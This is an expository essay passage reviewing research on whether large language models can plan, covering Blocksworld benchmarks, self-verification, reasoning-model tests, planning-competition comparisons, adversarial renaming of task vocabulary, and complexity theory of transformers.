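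GPT-4 produced a correct colouring at some point for 40 of the networks, but it never recognised one when criticising its own answers. In 39 of these cases it objected to links that did not exist. In the other, the correct colouring remained the final answer only because it came after the last round of criticism. In a separate test, GPT-4 accepted 2 of 100 correct colourings.

A second study extended the comparison to Blocksworld and to the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 100 problems of each kind. The table shows how many it solved:

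| Problem | One attempt | Criticising itself | Verifier reports the first error | Verifier picks from 15 separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that self-criticism generally makes results worse, and that a sound verifier helps mainly by letting the model guess again. This fits the results for graph colouring, where 15 unconnected guesses did as well as guesses guided by feedback, but not those for Blocksworld. In Blocksworld, self-criticism raised the score from 40 to 55, and GPT-4 solved 87 problems when the verifier named the first error in a plan, compared with 60 when it reported only that the plan was wrong.

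This result conflicts with Kambhampati's general statement that self-verification makes performance worse. Part of the confusion may come from what self-verification is compared with. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) found that self-criticism gave worse results than an external verifier, but self-criticism could still be better than no checking.

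GPT-4's ability to check plans also depended on the vocabulary. It rejected about 15% of valid plans in ordinary Blocksworld but 97% in the Mystery version. So it could check plans to some extent when the words were familiar, though it also accepted about 19% of invalid ones. These error rates were too high for its approval to replace the outside verifiers that the group recommends.

### Worked examples and taller stacks

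Chain-of-thought prompting was another popular remedy. The prompt includes solved examples with the reasoning written out, in the hope that the model will learn the procedure and apply it to new problems. A model that has learned the procedure should also solve problems larger than the examples.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this on an especially easy kind of Blocksworld task. All the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack, so the model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given. The examples had two or three blocks, and the 261 test tasks had between 3 and 20. The prompts ranged from reasoning that suits any PDDL task to a method that works only for single stacks:

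| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Reasoning for any PDDL task | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Method for any Blocksworld task | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Method for single stacks only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues stress that only the narrowest prompt gave GPT-4 close to its full improvement, and infer that the models were matching patterns in the examples. But in their own results, the prompt for any Blocksworld task gave GPT-4 most of the same gain, and it worked better than the narrowest prompt with Claude 3 Opus.

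Their evidence about stack height is stronger. With every prompt they used, accuracy dropped quickly once the stacks were taller than those in the examples. Building a stack of 20 blocks takes more steps than building a stack of 3 but uses the same procedure, so a model that had learned the procedure should have lost much less accuracy.

One possible explanation is that small errors add up over a long answer. To test this, Stechly and colleagues asked models to simplify long bracketed arithmetic expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. These problems involve only 118 different steps. Five models got all 118 right when they were given them one at a time, but they still failed to generalise from worked examples to longer expressions. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned the procedure, since they could carry out each step. This doesn't quite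 follow, because a model may do a step perfectly in isolation and still lose its place in a long expression. GPT-4 Turbo did generalise on one task, which was to track whether a coin was heads or tails. Its accuracy stayed above 90% until the problems reached 31 steps, though the task takes little more than counting.

### Optimistic claims and a better prompt

Meanwhile, other researchers reported much more encouraging results. The best-known paper was *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had early access to GPT-4. Sceptics cite it as a source of the belief that language models can reason and plan without special training, although it also lists planning among GPT-4's weaknesses. Other papers reported that models could solve simulated household tasks by alternating reasoning with action, or learn from written reflections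 on their own failures.

Kambhampati and colleagues also object that many of these tasks had no interacting subgoals, and argue that something other than the model often checked its output. In some studies, a simulator did this. In others, the task was to improve an essay, which has no exact standard of correctness. Where a person prompted the model repeatedly, Kambhampati suspects a "Clever Hans" effect, named after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. A person who knows the right answer can keep prompting until the model happens to produce it, and then credit the model.

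That diagnosis does not apply to *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025), which used the ordinary Blocksworld and Logistics tasks, formally checked the final plans, and gave the model no outside feedback while it worked. Its method, AoT+, uses prompt examples that show a search, with wrong turns and returns to earlier states, whereas chain-of-thought examples usually go straight to the solution. The AoT+ examples also restate and label the current state at regular intervals so that the model can refer back to it.

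| Method, with GPT-4 | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought examples | 35% | 14% |
| Search examples without restated states | 45% | 24% |
| AoT+ | 82% | 80% |
| Repeated feedback from an external verifier | 82% | 70% |

AoT+ thus matched or beat the sceptics' preferred arrangement while using less than a third as many tokens. It also raised Llama 3.1 405B's score on Blocksworld to 77%, but the smallest Llama model scored only 5%.

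These numbers suggest that losing track of the state was a large part of GPT-4's trouble. Restating the state was not enough, since the earlier prompt that had GPT-4 write out every state had left it at 36% on Blocksworld. Performance improved when the examples also showed a search. Oddly, the quality of that search hardly mattered. On the Game of 24, examples with random wrong turns led to 70% correct answers, and examples guided by human intuition led to 71%. Sel and colleagues take such results as a sign that the models already had some ability to plan and needed the right prompt to use it.

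A sceptic could object that people had to prepare suitable examples for each domain, the kind of hand-tailoring that Stechly and colleagues had criticised. The main experiments also kept the familiar names, so they cannot show whether GPT-4 was searching by the stated rules or using what it already knew about blocks and trucks. They do show that GPT-4 could do better in a familiar domain than its low 2023 scores had suggested, even without a verifier to correct it.

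## Tests of reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Kambhampati's group tested it on the tasks that ordinary models had failed, and it solved far more of them than the retrieval argument implied. Other researchers then tested models on harder tasks, and by 2026 the best models could compete with classical planners. However, reasoning models have also failed some puzzles that look much easier.

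### o1-preview

Valmeekam and colleagues used the same 600 small Blocksworld tasks as before, together with disguised versions and some longer tasks:

| Test | Number of tasks | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 600 | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, misleading words | 600 | 52.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, random strings | 600 | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 200 | 94% |
| Logistics, random strings | 200 | 52% |
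| Blocksworld, plans of 20 to 40 steps | 110 | 23.6% |

When the names in Blocksworld problems were replaced with random strings, o1-preview solved fewer than half as many. Ordinary models scored near zero on these problems, and o1-preview would have too if it had relied only on retrieval. Valmeekam and colleagues called it an "approximate reasoner".

Longer plans were as difficult as strange names. The longer tasks had 6 to 20 blocks, and most of those o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28 steps.

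The group also made 100 small tasks unsolvable by adding a condition that made the goal impossible to reach. o1-preview recognised 27 of them as unsolvable, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19, and wrote a plan that could not work for the other 54. This was still an advance, because earlier models had hardly ever reported that a task was impossible. In the version with random strings, o1-preview recognised only 16 unsolvable tasks and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible, so its judgements of whether a task could be solved were unreliable.

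The reasoning model took an average of 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocksworld task. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all of these tasks, taking about an eighth of a second on each.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al.) that reasoning models had a more basic limit. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles were a version of Blocksworld and a game of jumping checkers.

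Each model could solve a puzzle up to a certain size, beyond which its accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that size, the models also began to write fewer intermediate tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or for the checkers game did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

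Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, and blamed the design of the tests. A move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write down, so a model that can write 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks at most. Some models had stopped early and written that this was to keep the answer short. Worse, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to find one. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

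The Apple researchers revised their paper, dropping the impossible river crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they kept their conclusion. They replied that models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which require 127 or 255 moves, well within the output limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the failures began long before the models reached the limit, and suggests that the models misjudged how much they could write. That could explain an answer that stops early, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

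Another possible explanation, that small slips add up, doesn't fit the results well. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes T moves with probability pᵀ, which shrinks quickly as T grows. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If "almost" means 95%, it got each move right about 99.8% of the time, and at that rate it should have completed the 255 moves for eight disks about two times in three. The solutions it worked out for eight disks were almost always wrong, so its accuracy per move must have dropped as the puzzle grew.

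It is less clear that this has much to do with planning. The Tower of Hanoi has a fixed rule that gives the next move, so a model that fails after being told the rule has failed to follow a procedure rather than find one. The programs Lawsen collected don't prove that models can plan either, because the standard code is probably in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues point out. River Crossing with three pairs is a better test because the solution takes only 11 crossings and the difficulty lies in avoiding forbidden combinations later on. Most of the models failed it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four crossings. Lawsen's objections don't undermine this result, but the models tested date from early 2025.

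### Tasks from a planning competition

The best evidence for the optimists comes from the 2026 revision of a paper by Corrêa and colleagues, which compares language models with the programs that won the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the competition, 360 in all. A model could not have memorised the solutions to these tasks, though it could have seen others from the same domains. The tasks are also much larger than earlier ones. Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in *PlanBench*, and some plans run past 1,000 steps.

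Each model received the PDDL files for the task, solved examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and could not use tools. VAL then checked its plan. The three classical planners had up to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. Any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
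| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

A lead of 11 tasks from single attempts is narrow, and the order of the top two matters less than the fact that a general-purpose chatbot is level with specialised programs at all. The totals also hide large differences between domains:

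| Domain (45 tasks each) | What the plan must do | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | GPT-5 | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 34 | 31 | 21 | 29 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, respecting allergies | 44 | 40 | 38 | 23 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern with several robots | 25 | 18 | 10 | 21 |
| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 36 | 35 | 35 | 45 |
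| Rovers | Coordinate vehicles exploring a planet | 16 | 15 | 14 | 31 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked squares | 15 | 14 | 15 | 22 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 45 | 44 | 45 | 30 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by road | 30 | 34 | 27 | 33 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads because of its results in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions many times. It solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in those two domains, and 31 fewer in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. The planners also have different strengths, and someone who knew in advance which of the three was best for each domain could have solved 253 tasks.

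The losses probably have different causes. Miconic needs no lookahead, because an elevator can fetch and deliver its passengers one at a time, in four steps each. With up to 470 passengers, a plan can take 1,880 steps, so a model is more likely to lose track of its progress than to fail to find a plan. Sokoban is harder to solve by rule, because boxes can be pushed but not pulled, and one push into a corner can make the task unsolvable. Even Scorpion Maidu solved fewer than half of the Sokoban tasks. Rovers tasks can involve up to 29 vehicles.

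As with Miconic, some of the successes do not require lookahead. In Blocksworld, for example, the Gemini models' intermediate tokens often follow the rule of putting every block on the table first. Corrêa and colleagues did not test optimal planning, where they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage.

The models produced some impressively long valid plans. Several had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps in Miconic. Models of the kind that Apple tested had failed within the first hundred moves of a simpler puzzle.

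Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer tasks when they were disguised with random strings, compared with 26% fewer for GPT-5 and 41% fewer for DeepSeek-R1. It wrote many more intermediate tokens on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000. Those tokens show that it regularly recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of their rules, and could then draw on what it had learned about them. It never identified the other four domains. If recognition explained its success, its score should have fallen much more in the domains it didn't identify, but it lost seven tasks in each group.

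Only the planners had a time limit, so they would presumably have solved a few more tasks if given a day for each. But they ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues say that language models use several orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. Given these requirements, there is little reason to use a language model for a task already written in PDDL.

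### Names chosen to cause failure

Random strings are not necessarily the most confusing names for the parts of a task. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to find more confusing ones. The small model proposed a new name for every action, fact and object in a task, and a reasoning model then tried to solve the renamed task. The small model received a reward when the reasoning model failed, and a further reward for names far in meaning from the originals. A symbolic solver confirmed that each renamed task still had a solution.

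They tested the names on DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, both from 2025, using Blocksworld and two simple grid games. In one game the player has to reach an object, and in the other it has to fetch a key and unlock a door. These are the results when the models answered without outside help:

| Task and model | Original names | Random English words | Names from the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
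| Unlock a door, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Reach an object, DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
| Reach an object, o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

Obadinma and Zhu report that the attack cut performance by over 70% in about a third of the combinations of task, model and method they tried. In others the effect was small. For o4-mini on Blocksworld, the attacker's names hurt performance barely more than random words did. When DeepSeek-R1 could act one step at a time and see the result, its success rate at reaching an object fell only from 100% to 92%.

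In a follow-up experiment, Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each strange name from the rules of the game. It guessed most of them correctly, even for vocabularies that had made it fail, and then solved most of the translated tasks. The model could therefore recover the structure of the task and plan once it had done so, but it did not reliably do both when asked only for a plan. This is hard to reconcile with either the idea that it follows the stated rules whatever the words, as a classical planner does, or the idea that it could not handle the underlying problem. No one has yet tested these names on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose scores fell very little when the names were random strings.

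### Skills that planning seems to need

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tests eight skills that planning requires, using open-ended questions about 13 planning domains. A model may have to list every action available in a state, give the state after an action, name a fact that can never become true, or name one that must become true on the way to the goal. o1-preview correctly answered 89% of the questions about the next state and 80% of those about the best next action, but no more than 66% for any other skill. In the version published in 2026, Kokel and colleagues report that nearly all scores were below 65% and that models could not reliably identify even the available actions.

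Models can solve hard competition tasks and still fail at questions such as listing every available action. One reason is that making a plan does not require answering all such questions correctly. A model that overlooks one of twelve available actions gets the question wrong, but it can still choose a good action from the other eleven.

Huang and colleagues used the benchmark, in July 2026, to ask whether the eight skills depend on a single ability. They borrowed a method from educational testing that estimates the abilities of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In the version that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is

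P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) · σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the demands a question makes on each, and σ converts any number into a probability. Because the two terms are multiplied, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first term and a 10% chance on the second has a 9% chance overall.

Reasoning about single actions improved with larger models and more intermediate tokens, but reasoning about what is reachable hardly improved with either. On the hardest kind of question, which asks for an action that can never become available, the models averaged about 3%.

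Huang and colleagues then examined where the second ability fails. When they gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a complete, verified list of reachable facts, its score on questions about them rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%, mainly because the programs misdescribed the task. Whenever a program produced the correct list, the final answer was also correct.

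These results may not carry over to the strongest systems. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1, and Huang and colleagues say that larger models could behave differently. Weakness in the second ability should hurt performance in Sokoban, where one push can make the goal unreachable. Gemini 3.1 Pro did perform poorly there, but classical planners struggled with it as well.

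### Sliding tiles and corridors

GPT-5 solved more than half of the competition tasks, but it did much worse on a children's puzzle. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one gap in a three-by-three grid, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. No position needs more than 31 moves. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave four models 50 of these puzzles to solve without tools. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode did best, but solved only 8% with a plain prompt and 30% with worked examples of a search. With hints and up to three further attempts, each starting where the last had failed, it solved 68%. These solutions took 24 minutes on average and used more than twice as many moves as necessary.

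In a final test, a program listed the legal moves at each turn and updated the board after the model picked one. The models did not have to keep track of the tiles, but none solved a single puzzle. Most returned to a position they had already visited, which ended the run. Schepanowski and Ling see this as a failure of planning in its own right.

The test may be harsher than it looks, because the model saw only the current board, the legal moves and its own last move, and had to plan afresh at each step. As with the two switches, replanning after every step can fail to reach the goal even if each plan is valid. A system that found a shortest solution every time would never loop, so the models were not doing that. But the result is weak evidence about whether they could produce a whole valid plan at once, which GPT-5 sometimes did.

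In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all choice from Sokoban. Their puzzles are straight corridors with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box in between. Each has one shortest solution, which is to keep moving in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open model gpt-oss-120B still became unreliable once a solution needed more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues attribute this mostly to the models miscounting the squares. Giving GPT-5-mini a classical planner helped only modestly, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length to the planner.

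They describe the result as a limit on planning ahead, but the answer consists of one repeated move, so it is better evidence of a limit on counting. Poor counting will still ruin plans, and it may account for part of the poor Sokoban scores in the competition tasks, where models also have to keep track of positions on a grid. The 8-puzzle results are harder to explain away, because the tiles get in each other's way at almost every move and models have no rule as simple as the one for Blocksworld to follow.

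### Games whose rules the model must discover

All these tests state the rules in the prompt, but ARC-AGI-3 does not. The ARC Prize Foundation released this set of turn-based games in March 2026. A player has to try actions, work out what they do and what the goal might be, and then plan. The foundation reported at launch that people could solve all the games and that the leading models scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, a news report on an analysis of 160 of their runs.

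The scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated some of the games into algebra and solved five that no model had solved before. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these figures from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup.

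These games require more than planning, so a low score could come from misunderstanding the rules rather than bad planning. A high score is easier to interpret, because a player that cannot plan should not be able to finish games that require it. Astra's two results differ by 30 points, which shows how much the score depends on the software around the model.

Progress has been slower on the card game *Earthborne Rangers*, which the research group Epoch AI uses to test models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored modestly better than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only because they played better from the start. The researchers found no improvement in learning during play, and the models still made many tactical mistakes.

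### Compiling the verifier's signal

Kambhampati and colleagues explain the gains without crediting the models with planning in the full sense. An ordinary model can propose plans while a verifier rejects the bad ones. Reinforcement learning moves that testing into training, much as a compiler translates a program in advance so that it runs faster. The trained model no longer has the verifier, but its proposals are more likely to be ones the verifier would have accepted.

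This fits much of the evidence. It explains why scores jumped when companies began training models this way, as between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. It also explains why the models still produce invalid plans, since training changes only the probabilities, and why they do worse with unfamiliar names or very long tasks.

But the account describes where an ability came from and does not establish what the ability is. A verifier rewards any method that produces valid plans, so training could have given the model a large stock of remembered plans, a compact rule for each domain, or a general procedure for trying out actions, keeping track of the states and backing up from dead ends. Almost anyone would call the last of these planning, even though an outside signal taught it. Chess players also improve through wins and losses decided by the rules, and we do not conclude that they cannot look ahead. The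 intermediate tokens alone cannot show which method the model learned, because they may not describe how it reached its answer.

A sceptic who denies that the model plans therefore has to add that training gives it only methods tied to particular domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores with random strings are evidence against this, especially in the four domains that it never identified, but they are not conclusive. All eight domains are public, programs can generate endless tasks in them, and VAL can check the answers, so a company could easily have used such tasks in training, with or without disguised names. The companies do not publish enough detail for outsiders to tell whether they did.

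A cleaner test would use domains invented after the model was trained, with subgoals that interfere with each other and no simple rule that solves every task. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to this, and models' scores on it rose from below 1% to more than 70% in eight months. Developers could have trained models on similar games once they had seen the format, but that would have taught the models how to explore and plan in such games generally, not how to solve any particular one. If sceptics count this as compiled retrieval too, they will need to say what result would show planning instead.

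## What complexity theory proves about transformers and planning

Sceptics also argue, without relying on test scores, that a system spending constant time on each token cannot solve planning tasks of unlimited difficulty. Theorems about transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, support this argument when a model has to answer immediately, but not when it can first write as many intermediate tokens as it needs.

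### Constant time per token

Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. No program can answer every such question. A program can search for a proof, but the search may never end if the theorem does not follow. A language model that must reply with one word takes no longer on this question than on an easy one of the same length. In the slides for a 2024 talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati concludes that the difficulty of a task does not affect a model's ability to guess an answer.

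The time a transformer spends on each token grows with the length of the text, because it compares each new token with all the earlier ones, a process known as attention. But the number of layers, or stages of processing, is fixed, and each layer depends on the results of the one before. A network with 100 layers can do a lot of work in parallel, but no more than 100 stages in sequence. Following a plan of 500 actions seems to require more than 100 sequential stages, because each state depends on the previous one.

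Intermediate tokens remove this limit, because a model that writes 10,000 of them makes 10,000 passes through the network in sequence. The model can also write more for harder tasks, so the total time is no longer fixed. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this reply and respond that asking for a chain of thought changes the original prompt or training. That may be true, but it makes their argument weak against reasoning models, which routinely write such text.

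Kambhampati also says in his slides that asking a model to "pause" makes no difference. This is right if the pause is meaningless filler. The network could process a fixed string of filler at the same time as the question, so the extra tokens would add parallel work but no sequential steps.

### Four classes of problems

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with n, the length of the input. Polynomial growth is no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, soon becomes unmanageable. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰.

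| Class | Resources allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | A circuit of polynomial size whose depth stays the same for longer inputs | Multiplying two numbers |
| P | Polynomial time | Checking whether a written plan is valid |
| NP | Polynomial time to check a proposed solution | Deciding whether a Blocksworld task has a plan of at most k moves |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time | Deciding whether a planning task has any plan |

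The circuits in TC0 consist of simple gates, including one that outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Each class in the table includes all the problems in the classes above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as everything in NP.

Most researchers believe that the four classes are different, but proofs are scarce. Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that even TC0 and P could turn out to be the same.

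### Deciding whether a plan exists

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proved that deciding whether a planning task has a valid plan is PSPACE-complete.

One half of the proof shows that polynomial memory is enough. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, and a plan never has to visit a state twice, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ actions. Such a plan may be too long to store, but a program can establish that it exists without storing it. To check whether one state can be reached from another within N steps, the program tries every possible halfway state. For each, it checks whether the halfway state can be reached within N/2 steps and whether the end can be reached from there within another N/2. It splits each half in the same way until only single actions are left. At any moment it has to store about one state for each level of splitting,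 and there are about n levels. For 100 facts, that is 100 states of 100 bits each, or little more than a kilobyte, though the running time would be astronomical.

The other half shows that planning is as hard as any other problem in PSPACE. Bylander turns any computation with limited memory into a planning task. The facts record the symbol in each memory cell, the machine's position and its internal state. The actions carry out the machine's rules, and the goal is for the machine to answer yes. A plan exists exactly when the machine answers yes, so a fast method for every planning task would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

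Limiting planning to simple actions does not make it much easier, since the proof needs only two preconditions and two effects per action. For actions with one precondition and one effect, the exact difficulty is still unknown. In *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) used a logic solver to show that with six facts (64 states), no such task has a shortest plan longer than 39 actions. They could not determine how this limit grows as facts are added.

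Bylander stresses that the result holds for any kind of planner, including those that react step by step and those that reuse old cases. The result applies equally to language models and people. Bylander adds that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. So failing to solve every planning task quickly is not evidence that a system cannot plan.

### What transformers can compute

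Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities depend on the number of intermediate tokens:

| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems that a program can solve with about log n bits of memory |
| About n | Anything a machine with fixed memory can do in one reading of the input, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps |
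| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems in P |

The first row comes from earlier work, in which researchers built a small circuit for each part of each layer and joined the circuits together. Because the number of layers is fixed, so is the depth of the whole circuit. The proof assumes that the network's numbers have about log n bits of precision, roughly what it takes to write down a position in the text.

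The first two rows imply a limit on planning that makes the constant-time argument rigorous and needs no unproved assumption. Every problem in those rows can be solved with logarithmic memory, and a classic theorem shows that PSPACE-complete problems cannot. So no transformer that answers at once can correctly decide, for tasks of every size, whether a plan exists.

To prove the result in the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each intermediate token records one step: the symbol the machine wrote, which way it moved and its new internal state. To find the symbol at the current position, the transformer adds up all the movements so far, finds the last time the machine was at that position, and reads the symbol written then. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run a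 transformer for polynomially many tokens in polynomial time, so a transformer limited to that many tokens cannot solve problems outside P.

The imitation requires an idealised transformer, whose attention gives equal weight to some earlier tokens and none to the others, and which rescales its numbers in a slightly unusual way. The upper limits hold without these assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves the related result that a network whose numbers have a fixed number of bits can use T intermediate steps to compute anything that a circuit of size T can.

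Intermediate tokens make a difference in a game where someone shuffles five cups many times and the player has to work out where each cup ends up. A transformer can use the tokens to write down the arrangement after each shuffle. Theorists widely believe that without them, no transformer can find the final arrangement for every number of shuffles.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested small transformers on mathematical problems of this kind. The transformers answered correctly at every length tested when they had their intermediate tokens. Erasing the tokens reduced their accuracy to chance, and lowered the accuracy of larger open reasoning models on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points. These results suggest that the models use the tokens to compute their answers, though the theorems do not require the tokens to be readable or to describe how the model reached its answer.

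Transformers can add sequential steps without writing text by running the same layers repeatedly on their own internal activity. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) also covers these "looped" transformers, which can likewise carry out polynomial-time computations.

### Unlimited output and external memory

Without a limit on output, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023), Dale Schuurmans showed this for a language model connected to an external memory, but a separate program interpreted the model's output, so the model did not perform all of the computation itself.

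Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed that program. In their scheme, the model reads a short window at the start of a long string, adds its output to the end, and moves the window forward one symbol. They expressed a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, as 2,027 rules for such a system. With a single prompt they wrote, Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every rule correctly, as long as it always chose its most probable token. Given an unlimited string, the model could therefore run any program, including a classical planner.

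This refutes the claim that the architecture itself rules out planning, but it is weak evidence that language models plan. The researchers supplied the program, and Gemini only carried out its steps, as a computer chip does, and a chip can't plan without planning software. Universality may not require training either. *Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, 2026) cites work by Lewandowski and colleagues that found similar abilities in language models with random parameters, though nobody would expect an untrained network to solve a Blocksworld task when asked.

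### Limits that apply to every planner

Unless P equals PSPACE, no transformer can solve every planning task with polynomially many intermediate tokens. But the same limit applies to every planner that runs in polynomial time, and classical planners are complete only if they are allowed more than polynomial time.

A classical program does have one advantage on very long computations, because it can erase and reuse its memory. The halfway method above needs only a kilobyte because it overwrites old states. An ordinary transformer keeps everything it writes, so an exponentially long computation would require an exponentially long text.

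Many standard domains are far easier than the general problem. *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (Gupta and Nau, 1992) showed that finding a valid plan in Blocksworld is easy, because putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks takes at most two moves per block. Finding a shortest plan, however, is NP-hard.

The difficulty comes from what Gupta and Nau call deadlocks, not from the kind of conflict in the three-block task, which a simple method solves in the fewest possible moves. Suppose that A sits on B, C sits on D, and the goal is to swap A and C. Neither can go straight to its final place because the other is in the way, so one of them has to go on the table first, which adds a move. In a large task, many deadlocks can overlap, and moving one block to the table may resolve several at once, so the hard part is choosing the smallest set of blocks to move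 this way.

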